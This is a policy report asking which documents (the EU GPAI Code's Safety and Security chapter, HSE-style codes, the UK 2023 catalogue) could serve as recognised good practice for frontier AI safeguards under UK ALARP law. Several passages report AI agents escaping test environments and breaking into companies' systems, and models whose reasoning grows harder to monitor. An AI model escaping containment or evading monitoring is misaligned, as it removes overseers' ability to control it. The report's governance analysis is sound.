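# Which Documents Could Serve as Recognised Good Practice for Frontier AI Safeguards

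## How UK safety law uses good practice, and how a document comes to be recognised

In the United Kingdom, a business whose work puts people at risk generally has a legal duty to reduce that risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and its main enforcer is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. Parliament mostly did not specify which precautions are enough, so inspectors and companies usually decide by comparing what the company does with good practice, meaning the codes, guidance and standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law.

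Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have no recognised set of this kind. The many candidates include a European code, international standards, government guidance and the developers' own policies. Whether a UK regulator could recognise any of them depends on the rules for recognition, which are more exact than the phrase "good practice" suggests.

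A safeguard for a frontier model is any technical or organisational measure that lowers the chance or severity of serious harm from it. Developers train models to refuse help with weapons, and they run filters over what users type and what the model writes. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that such guardrails and filters are common in commercial systems but not infallible. Other safeguards protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters. Developers also need to contain models during testing. Rough describes an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents from an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet and hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face. Filters on a public product do not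 prevent accidents of that sort. Organisational safeguards include tests before release, incident reports, and rules on who may decide to release a model.

### Reasonable practicability

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that the precautions would demand. An owner who can show a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, has met the duty without taking the precautions. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide mainly for staff new to the regulator, takes its definition from this part of the judgment.

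The judgment also requires the owner to do the weighing before the accident, in a sentence that Bampton (2025) quotes in conference slides on ALARP. Drawing on their work as consultants to hazardous sites, Rushton and Finch (2018) conclude in *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* that, on a strict reading, only a defence that the company prepared beforehand will help it in court.

The ALARP test favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP the company must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than its estimated benefit. HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five staff bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could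 kill 150 people clearly would not. HSE offers no simple formula for the cases in between. One of its guiding factors is that the larger the risk, the further the cost may exceed the benefit before a company can refuse the measure. Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, which Rushton and Finch quote, a defendant accused of failing in such a duty must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

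### Why regulators start from good practice

In most cases HSE does not expect a company to make this computation afresh for every precaution, and with good reason, since risk and sacrifice come in different units and the estimates behind them are poor. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn note for inspectors of major-hazard sites, put the uncertainty in the frequency of an accident at an order of magnitude or more. According to the note, where good practice fully covers the situation, the company need not work through risk, cost and feasibility again, because those who established the good practice already did so. The legal duty stays with the company, which must still show that the good practice is relevant and up to date.

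HSE decides what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade associations, unions, other departments, safety professionals and suppliers. According to HSE, most of the argument with a company is then about whether the good practice is relevant and how well the company has applied it. A company that wants to do something different must show that its own measures control the risk at least as effectively. Rushton and Finch explain that relying on good practice can shorten an ALARP demonstration. In the shortest version, the company claims only that the activity falls entirely within the scope of relevant good practice and that it follows that practice. In the longest, the company reviews how far good practice covers the activity, closes the gaps, looks for further measures, and either adopts each one or justifies leaving it out.

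The case for this shortcut looks stronger for frontier AI than for a chemical plant. Engineers can estimate how often explosions happen from the record of earlier plants, but nobody has a comparable record for a model that might help someone make a pathogen. However, the shortcut depends on someone having done the original weighing well, and the same lack of data makes that harder.

### What HSE counts as a source

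The fullest account is in HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), guidance for its own inspectors. Good practice there means the risk-control standards that HSE has examined and accepted as enough to meet the law, provided that a company applies them properly and to a case that they fit. HSE separates this from best practice, which usually means a standard above the legal minimum. It lists the sources in this order:

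1. Approved Codes of Practice (ACOPs), which have a special legal status.
2. HSE's own guidance.
3. Guidance from other government departments.
4. Standards from standards-making organisations, such as the international bodies ISO and IEC.
5. Guidance agreed by a body that represents an industry or occupation, such as a trade federation or professional institution.
6. Unwritten practice, if it is well defined and established in the sector.

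HSE already recognises ACOPs and its own guidance as sources of good practice. It may also recognise lower sources, such as a standard or trade guide, but until it does, the document is only a candidate. HSE does not explicitly rank these lower sources, though their order suggests a ranking.

HSE considers it a fallacy that a practice becomes good practice because the most careful firms follow it. Some firms go beyond good practice by choice, and inspectors should not enforce the stricter standard on others until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. A firm may even relax a standard it imposed on itself to one that HSE accepts as ALARP. By the same reasoning, the strictest AI developer's policy would not bind other developers by example alone.

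Recognition is not permanent, because good practice may change as technology improves, controls get cheaper, or people learn more about the hazard. When a standard rises, HSE expects companies to examine existing plant and upgrade it where reasonably practicable.

### Approved Codes of Practice and ordinary guidance

Under section 16 of the 1974 Act, HSE may write a code itself or approve all or part of one that somebody else has issued or proposes to issue. Before approving a code, HSE must consult the government departments and other bodies it considers appropriate, and any others the Secretary of State directs it to consult. It must then obtain the Secretary of State's consent. HSE issues a written notice identifying the code, the date approval takes effect and the legal provisions the code covers. It follows the same process to revise a code, and it can withdraw approval after further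 consultation and with the Secretary of State's consent.

A code approved under section 16 must give practical guidance on an existing legal requirement, whether in the general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the Act, health and safety regulations, or certain older statutes. HSE could approve the useful chapter of a foreign AI code and leave out the rest, but only if that chapter helped somebody comply with one of these requirements.

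Section 17 sets out the legal effect of an approved code. Departing from the code is not in itself an offence, but in a prosecution the court may consider any provision of the code that it finds relevant. If the prosecution proves that the defendant did not observe that provision, the court must treat the corresponding part of the alleged breach as proved, unless the defendant satisfies the court that they complied with the law in some other way. The prosecution can therefore rely on the code instead of arguing from first principles about what precautions would be adequate.

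Ordinary guidance has no such effect in court. According to HSE (2024), following an ACOP is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters the code covers, while following HSE guidance is "normally" enough. People are free to take other action instead of following the guidance and face no presumption of fault if they do, although inspectors may refer to it.

### The conditions for recognition

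Paragraph 3.9 of the 2003 guidance sets out the conditions that good practice must meet before HSE recognises it. The practice must take account of individual risk (the risk to the person most exposed), societal risk (the risk of events that harm many people at once) and societal concerns, where these are relevant. It must also reflect the sacrifice and benefits involved, the technical feasibility of the proposed controls, and how much control they achieve.

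HSE also prefers some kinds of control to others. Good practice should make the most of inherent safety, the elimination of hazards, and physical engineering controls at the source of the risk. It should minimise the need for procedures and protective equipment, which depend on people behaving as planned. HSE wrote this for machinery and chemicals, so it applies to software only by analogy, though the analogy is not hard to draw. A model that never learned how to culture a pathogen is closer to eliminating the hazard than one that learned how and usually refuses to explain it, and a rule that staff should review suspicious accounts is a procedure.

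The good practice must also clearly define its scope and the circumstances in which it is relevant. Finally, it must be possible to specify the practice clearly, either in writing or as a well-defined practice that the sector has adopted.

These conditions date from 2003. HSE (2025) is reviewing the ALARP guidelines for inspectors and now describes the earlier set as historical. It does not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework, which classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, or broadly acceptable. That framework comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), where HSE reported that most respondents to its consultation thought good practice had the right emphasis. The ALARP test is in daily use, and in November 2025 the government published *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for applying it in the nuclear industry. The 2003 conditions remain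 the best available statement of what HSE looks for, though the review may reword them.

### When good practice is not enough

Under paragraph 3.7 of the same guidance, a company can follow good practice and still fall short of the law when the hazard is high, meaning one accident could hurt a great many people, and the good practice only partly covers the circumstances. The company then has to review its accident scenarios, find and follow the good practice that applies, look for other effective measures, and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. Where the consequences could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. Under this approach, a developer that defended a weak safeguard by arguing that misuse is unlikely would be relying on the kind of argument to which HSE gives less weight.

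Such gaps are not rare. The withdrawn note for major-hazard inspectors said that good practice may not exist for some hazards, and that most guidance for onshore industries did not adequately address risks to the public. An earlier version of HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* said the detailed ALARP guidance was meant for unusual work where good practice is not yet established, or for work that carries a risk of disaster, such as at petrochemical and nuclear installations. Frontier AI plausibly meets both descriptions. Any document a regulator recognised for it would therefore be a minimum, and the developer would still have to ask what more it could reasonably do.

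### Who could recognise anything for frontier AI

No UK regulator now applies an ALARP duty to frontier models as such. HSE deals with AI as something that employers use. The January 2026 board minutes of HSE (2026) record that the law requires duty-holders, the firms and people under a legal duty, to manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI. This covers a warehouse that lets an AI system direct its forklifts. The minutes do not extend the duty to training a general-purpose model and releasing it to the public. A lawyer might try to apply section 3 of the 1974 Act, which contains a wide duty towards people outside one's employment, to a developer with British operations.

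The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models before and after release, has the expertise but is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The first gap it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It adds that most of the leading models are developed by firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

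Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but Rough found that the government had not introduced it by October 2026. Ministers had also not used their power under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make AI safety regulations. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

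The government's own proposals are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presented the plan as stronger protection for essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, against AI risks that include systems evading human oversight. An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interpreted the government's new clause as giving it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Even if Smith is right, a power to inspect would not itself require developers to reduce risk. The Commons was considering Lords amendments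 to the Bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Ministers do not seem inclined to go further. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI because, he said, it could cut Britain off from the most advanced models. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. For now, we can only ask which documents could fill the role if someone created it.

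### Authority, specificity and independence

HSE's scheme yields two tests for any candidate document, and the absence of a regulator makes a third necessary.

Authority is the legal or institutional weight behind a document, and the consequences of ignoring it. HSE does not state authority as a condition, but it is implicit in the list of sources and in the fact that an ACOP, unlike guidance, can shift the burden of proof in court. The closest equivalent to an ACOP for frontier AI is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which belongs to another legal system.

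Specificity is how far a document lets two assessors reach the same verdict on whether a safeguard meets it. HSE's conditions on defined scope and clear specification include a version of this. This report uses a stricter version because frontier AI has no inspectorate. An HSE inspector can interpret a vague phrase in a code by drawing on colleagues, earlier cases and long knowledge of the industry. Without an inspectorate to provide that help, assessors of frontier AI safeguards have to rely more on the text itself.

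Independence is how far the authors, the funders and those who judge compliance are separate from the developers being judged. HSE does not require it, and its list includes guidance from trade federations. HSE can accept such guidance because, even when an industry writes the first draft, HSE decides whether to recognise it. For an ACOP, HSE also consults trade unions, professional bodies and advocacy groups as well as businesses, and a minister must then consent. Without a regulator to provide that check, the document itself has to be tested for independence. The MPs' committee identified a related gap, the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

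HSE's other conditions, on weighing risk against cost and on eliminating hazards rather than controlling them through procedures, still matter. But they are harder to apply to a whole document, because the answer depends on the particular safeguard, what it costs and what it would prevent.

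## The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them by methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The article is brief and gives developers little help in judging whether their filters are good enough. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to supply the detail, whose Safety and Security chapter covers frontier safeguards.

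### Who drafted the chapter, and for whom

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups on risk assessment, technical mitigation and internal governance. The chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement with the final text, and the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces both in *Safety & Security Chapter*. In the statement, they describe nine months of work and several drafts, with comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. Developers could therefore press for changes but did not control the drafting.

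The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that few models exceeded when the Act passed. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. HSE wants good practice to define the circumstances in which it is relevant. The chapter defines them by reference to a legal category that could come to cover more companies than the drafters assumed.

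The chairs also asked for regular reviews of the Code, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for ongoing guidance from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

### The ten commitments and the risk cycle

A company that signs the chapter makes ten commitments:

1. Adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk.
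2. Identify the systemic risks from each model.
3. Analyse each of those risks.
4. Set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide by them whether to proceed.
5. Put safety mitigations in place, such as filters and training the model to refuse.
6. Protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and unauthorised access.
7. Give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market.
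8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation.
9. Track and report serious incidents.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

Commitments 2 to 6 form a cycle. The company begins with four risks that it must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, working from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

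For the analysis, the company gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and forecasts, and evaluates the model itself. It then works out the pathways to harm and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

The company next compares the result with its own criteria. For the four compulsory risks, these must include measurable levels of model capability, called tiers, with at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company adds a safety margin because its tests may have missed some of the model's capabilities, or users may find a way round the safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. Otherwise, it must take measures such as withholding or restricting the model and adding mitigations, then repeat identification, analysis and acceptance. It must complete the full cycle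 at least once before the model goes on the market, run lighter checks during development, and monitor the model after release.

A developer meets Commitment 5 of the Code once its mitigations bring risk below the level it has defined as acceptable. ALARP would still require that developer to consider any further measure and adopt it unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. A UK regulator therefore could not treat a finding of acceptable risk under the Code as an ALARP demonstration.

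### Legal effect compared with an Approved Code of Practice

The EU Code applies only to companies that sign it, whereas prosecutors can use an HSE-approved code against any company that has the underlying duty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the Commission updates as companies join, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and it is still not listed. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not listed either.

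The EU's process for endorsing a code is broadly similar to HSE's, since HSE can also approve a code that somebody else wrote. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the experts' text is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

Following the Code gives a company less certainty than following an ACOP, which settles compliance on the matters it covers. Article 55 lets providers "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published, but it reserves the formal presumption of conformity for such standards. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) therefore overstates the position when it describes signature as creating a presumption of compliance. The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a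 signatory could in principle carry out every measure and still be in breach. In practice, this risk is probably small while the Commission both endorses the Code and enforces the Act, and the Commission promises signatories more legal certainty than other companies get.

The Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it still has the duties in Article 55. It must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means", much as a company that departs from an ACOP must. However, the non-signatory has to satisfy the Act, not the Code, and no individual measure in the Code shifts the burden of proof against it, whereas a provision of an ACOP can.

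The Commission can impose fines for breaches of the Act but not of the Code, although Article 101 requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

The original Act gave the Commission a way to bind companies that refused to sign the code. Under Article 56(6), it could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision made under the Act, and so give the code "general validity" throughout the Union. This was the Act's closest equivalent to HSE's power of approval. The Commission went no further than finding the code adequate, and the EU has since amended the Act. A June 2026 summary of the amendments by BILL, a legislative alert service, lists the removal of this power. The summary lists no changes between Articles 50 and 56, so the duties in Article 55 appear unchanged.

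The original Act also allowed the Commission to write its own common rules if a code proved inadequate. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes that fallback as part of the amended system, though in a passage about labelling AI-generated content. The Commission has found this Code adequate, so it could not use the fallback against Meta today.

The Act's territorial reach would interest British ministers more than any of this. Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The MPs' committee was troubled that most leading developers are outside the UK's jurisdiction, whereas the EU regulates them through access to its market.

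### What "appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art" mean

Three terms in the glossary largely determine how demanding the chapter is. The most common is "appropriate", which describes a measure that is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the company uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The definition sets no level of safety. A filter is appropriate if it reduces the risk enough to meet the criteria the company writes for acceptable risk.

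Under the Code, "best practice" means whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best methods at the time. HSE uses the term for a standard above the legal minimum, which has no regulatory standing until HSE recognises it, whereas the Code lets providers confer that standing themselves. If there are only 5 to 15 providers, a few of them can change the standard, including by lowering it. If most of them stopped giving outside testers early access to new models, early access would no longer be best practice, even if the testers objected.

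Companies' public documents give some evidence of what providers already accepted when the Code was in draft. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling et al., April 2025) compared the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments, measure by measure, with safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This is evidence against the complaint that the drafters invented their requirements, and it would help a regulator who had to show that the measures were feasible.

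Stelling and colleagues said they were not assessing legal compliance. A passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it, and a company's engineers may not do what it has publicly promised. They also used a draft, which the chairs later condensed to ten commitments.

The glossary defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Since providers determine best practice, something or someone else must determine what goes beyond it, but the chapter doesn't say what or who. A signatory must record why it chose a particular method and show the record to the AI Office on request. The Office can disagree, but it has no agreed list or procedure to cite.

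The chapter requires at least state-of-the-art model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation, and signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to test whether their mitigations work. The mitigations themselves, such as filters, need only be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust" against people trying to defeat them. However, a recital states that appropriate measures will "often" require the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

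### A proposal for settling the state of the art

The most developed attempt to fill this gap is *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and The Future Society, a think tank. It argues that providers' practice alone cannot determine the state of the art, and that anyone, including academics and civil society, may advance it if their claims survive a process such as peer review or independent reproduction. One of its 17 authors, Marta Ziosi, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code.

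The three proposed criteria come from EU legal precedent. Availability means providers could feasibly adopt a measure now. Proportionality means the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, and high or uncertain risk justifies more demanding measures. Verifiability means people other than the provider can check the claims made for the measure.

The process would begin with monitoring for gaps in current methods. Anybody could then submit evidence for a measure that fills a gap. The AI Office would decide whether the measure met the criteria, with help from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. In a summary under the same title, The Future Society (2026) adds recommendations for the Office, including guidance on how to judge effectiveness, secure channels for evidence, and a public register of state-of-the-art measures with restricted access to sensitive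 details.

Two hypothetical filters against biological weapons, with invented figures, illustrate how the criteria would apply. The first blocks 99 per cent of dangerous test requests and wrongly refuses one ordinary biology question in a thousand. The second blocks 99.9 per cent but wrongly refuses one ordinary question in fifty. Companies could adopt either, so both are available. An outside laboratory could run the same test on each, so both are verifiable. Proportionality would rule out a third filter that blocked fewer dangerous requests than the first and wrongly refused more ordinary questions, but it does not decide between these two, because each is better in one respect. The precautionary part of the criterion favours the stricter filter for a risk this severe, but does not settle how many wrongful refusals are acceptable.

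ALARP leaves the same kind of question open, but HSE can draw on a body of practice it has already judged. The register would be a first step towards a similar body of practice, because each entry would count as recognition in HSE's sense.

Verification is harder for dangerous subjects. A convincing test of a biological filter uses questions that nobody should publish, so only a small group with clearance could reproduce the result. Restricted access to the register would help, but it would not allow the open scrutiny by the wider expert community on which the memo's argument partly depends.

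The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Scientific Panel has 60 members and has held its first meeting. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The Future Society regards the Taskforce as a short-term way of telling providers what the state of the art is. Researchers and smaller companies outside the Taskforce would learn more from a register.

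### Where the chapter is exact and where it is open

Some of the chapter's provisions are precise enough for a non-expert to check, but they often appear alongside others on the same subject that experts could dispute at length.

| Subject | Exact provision | Open provision |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | At least 20 business days, as the period suitable for most risks and methods | "Adequate" access, computing budget and staff |
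| Model Report | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | A "detailed" justification of why the risks are acceptable |
| Outside evaluators | No financial, operational or management dependence on the company | An "adequate number" of evaluators for monitoring after release |
| Serious incidents | First report within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Detail "appropriate" to the severity of the incident |
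| Acceptable risk | At least one capability tier that the model has not reached | Tiers and safety margin "appropriate" to the risk |
| Safety mitigations | None | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" |

The chapter's provisions are exact about time, paperwork and who does the testing, but not about how well a safeguard must work. Suppose a skilled outsider needs 40 hours to get past a model's biological safeguards. One assessor might consider this sufficiently robust because most malicious users would give up. Another might disagree because a single success could be enough and the method might spread online. The chapter provides no basis for ruling out either judgement.

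Even the firm figures allow some flexibility. The 20 business days are an example of a suitable period, so a company could defend a shorter one. The definition of an independent evaluator, one of the best parts of the chapter, requires both financial independence from the company and freedom from its control in reaching conclusions. But it sets no threshold for financial dependence. A testing firm that earns a tenth of its income from one developer is probably not dependent on it, and one that earns nine-tenths surely is, but cases in between are unclear. A company may also go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. In the latter case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

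This unevenness would be less of an obstacle for a new British regulator with HSE's power to approve part of a code. It could adopt the reporting deadlines, the random samples and the definition of an independent evaluator almost unchanged, but not "sufficiently robust", which would fail HSE's condition on clear specification. The regulator would also need its own access to the evidence, because the AI Office receives Model Reports with redactions only where national security law requires them, while the public gets a summary at most.

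Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, shows how the drafters could have written more of the chapter. Much like an ACOP, it states a general duty to define responsibilities clearly, then describes arrangements that normally count as fulfilling it. In these arrangements, a board committee oversees systemic risk, the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing it, and a separate executive who runs neither monitors it. Someone else, with an internal audit function, provides assurance to the board. A company may organise itself differently, but it is then no longer presumed to have fulfilled the duty.

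In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on Commitment 8. It interprets the commitment's wording using ordinary legal methods, draws on best practices in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist helps different assessors reach similar conclusions, and borrowing from other industries avoids relying on what AI companies accept among themselves. However, this approach is harder to apply to safeguards than to organisational structure, because other industries have long experience of risk committees but none of jailbroken language models.

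### Enforcement since August 2026

The Code had no enforcement behind it for its first year, until the AI Office acquired its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It has also opened a secure reporting tool for whistleblowers, as the Code's chairs had requested.

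The 2026 amendments added powers to enter business premises, examine records and question staff, according to the EU's official text. These powers apply to AI systems, including products a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. But the duties in Article 55 apply to the underlying models, for which the Office relies on the powers it gained in August.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler also writes that supervision had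 been very cooperative until then, and that the Office now expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way. If that is how officials think, the Code is already the standard for companies that never signed it.

The summer's hacking incidents were a harder test. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo (2026) reports that, according to EU officials, both companies had told the Commission before the news became public. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and followed up with formal requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) confirms that the Commission had demanded information from both by 9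 October. The requests to leading developers cover external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Code already treats this as relevant, since its examples of what a Model Report should contain include a model's written reasoning becoming less legible to humans.

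The Commission may soon open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing proceedings against both companies, possibly to open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

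The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Both escapes happened during testing, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Code's wording supports that reading, because signatories recognise that they should assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. But fines depend on the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission cannot use fines to enforce the promise that OpenAI and Anthropic made about containment.

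### Do the developers still set their own standard?

Critics of the Code say the AI Office is enforcing criteria that the developers wrote. Martino Lena argues that the Code identifies the steps at which a company must disclose information but lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it, which can make a value judgement look like a technical result.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. In capability tests, the model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, so the results did not show whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, a cautious choice that risks overstating the danger and that it partly disclosed. A company that counted refusals as failures would report a less capable model from the same behaviour, and might place it in a lower risk tier.

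In another example, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway because it regarded the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurement would not have settled that decision. Martino Lena does not call either decision wrong, but she objects that the Code does not oblige a company to present such decisions as choices that outsiders could contest.

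Other critics focus on verification. Uuk reports that The Future Society, two other groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. Some developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, want a larger role for industry, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

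The Code's defenders reasonably point out that although a company may write its own criteria, it must make the tiers measurable, justify them, add a safety margin, and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. In most cases independent evaluators must also test the model, and the Office can now run its own evaluations. A fixed pass mark might also be out of date within months. Martino Lena concedes that it is overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. She proposes a public list, owned by the AI Office, of the stages at which such judgements arise. Companies would have to record their decision at each stage so that the Office could compare them and challenge the outliers.

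British safety law also requires companies to argue their own case, so letting them write their own criteria is not in itself disqualifying. But an HSE inspector can usually compare a company's argument with practice that HSE has already accepted. The AI Office has a checklist for governance but nothing equivalent for the strength of a filter, so the critics are right for now, even if the design is sound. Much depends on whether the Office has enough staff to read the justifications closely and test them. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people for the Office's AI safety unit alone. The amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, promises the Office "adequate resources" but gives no figure.

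## The UK government's 2023 catalogue of emerging safety processes

The UK Government published a list of frontier safeguards, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on 27 October 2023, five days before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park. The list came out almost two years before the EU Code and has none of the Code's legal backing.

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, had asked the leading developers in September to publish their safety policies before the summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on the day the catalogue came out. The UK Government had asked them to cover the same nine areas of safety that the catalogue uses as headings, so a reader could compare a company's policy with it point by point. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a government press release of the same day, explained that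 officials were publishing "emerging processes" because nobody had yet established best practice for frontier AI.

### The nine processes

1. Responsible capability scaling: deciding in advance which levels of risk call for which safeguards, and when to pause.
2. Model evaluations and red teaming: testing models for dangerous abilities, and attacking them as an adversary would.
3. Model reporting and information sharing with governments, other developers and the public.
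4. Security controls, including protection of model weights.
5. A reporting structure through which outsiders can tell the developer about vulnerabilities.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks.
7. Research on the risks that AI poses.
8. Preventing and monitoring misuse, with filters, identity checks on users and plans for withdrawing a model.
9. Data input controls and audits, to find and remove training data that could make a model more dangerous.

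Many leading companies had already committed to processes 2 to 7 in July 2023, and the government added the other three. Each process combines practices that some developers already followed with ideas from academics and civil society, and the text seldom distinguishes between them. It notes that developers were already publishing model cards, which summarise a model's properties and limits. It also recommends giving outside testers a version of the model without the safeguards, but does not record whether any developer did this in 2023. Whether a practice was already in use would matter to HSE, whose sources include established practice but not untried proposals.

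The catalogue does well on independent authorship. Its acknowledgements list bodies such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, but no developers. However, the government showed the companies the text before publication.

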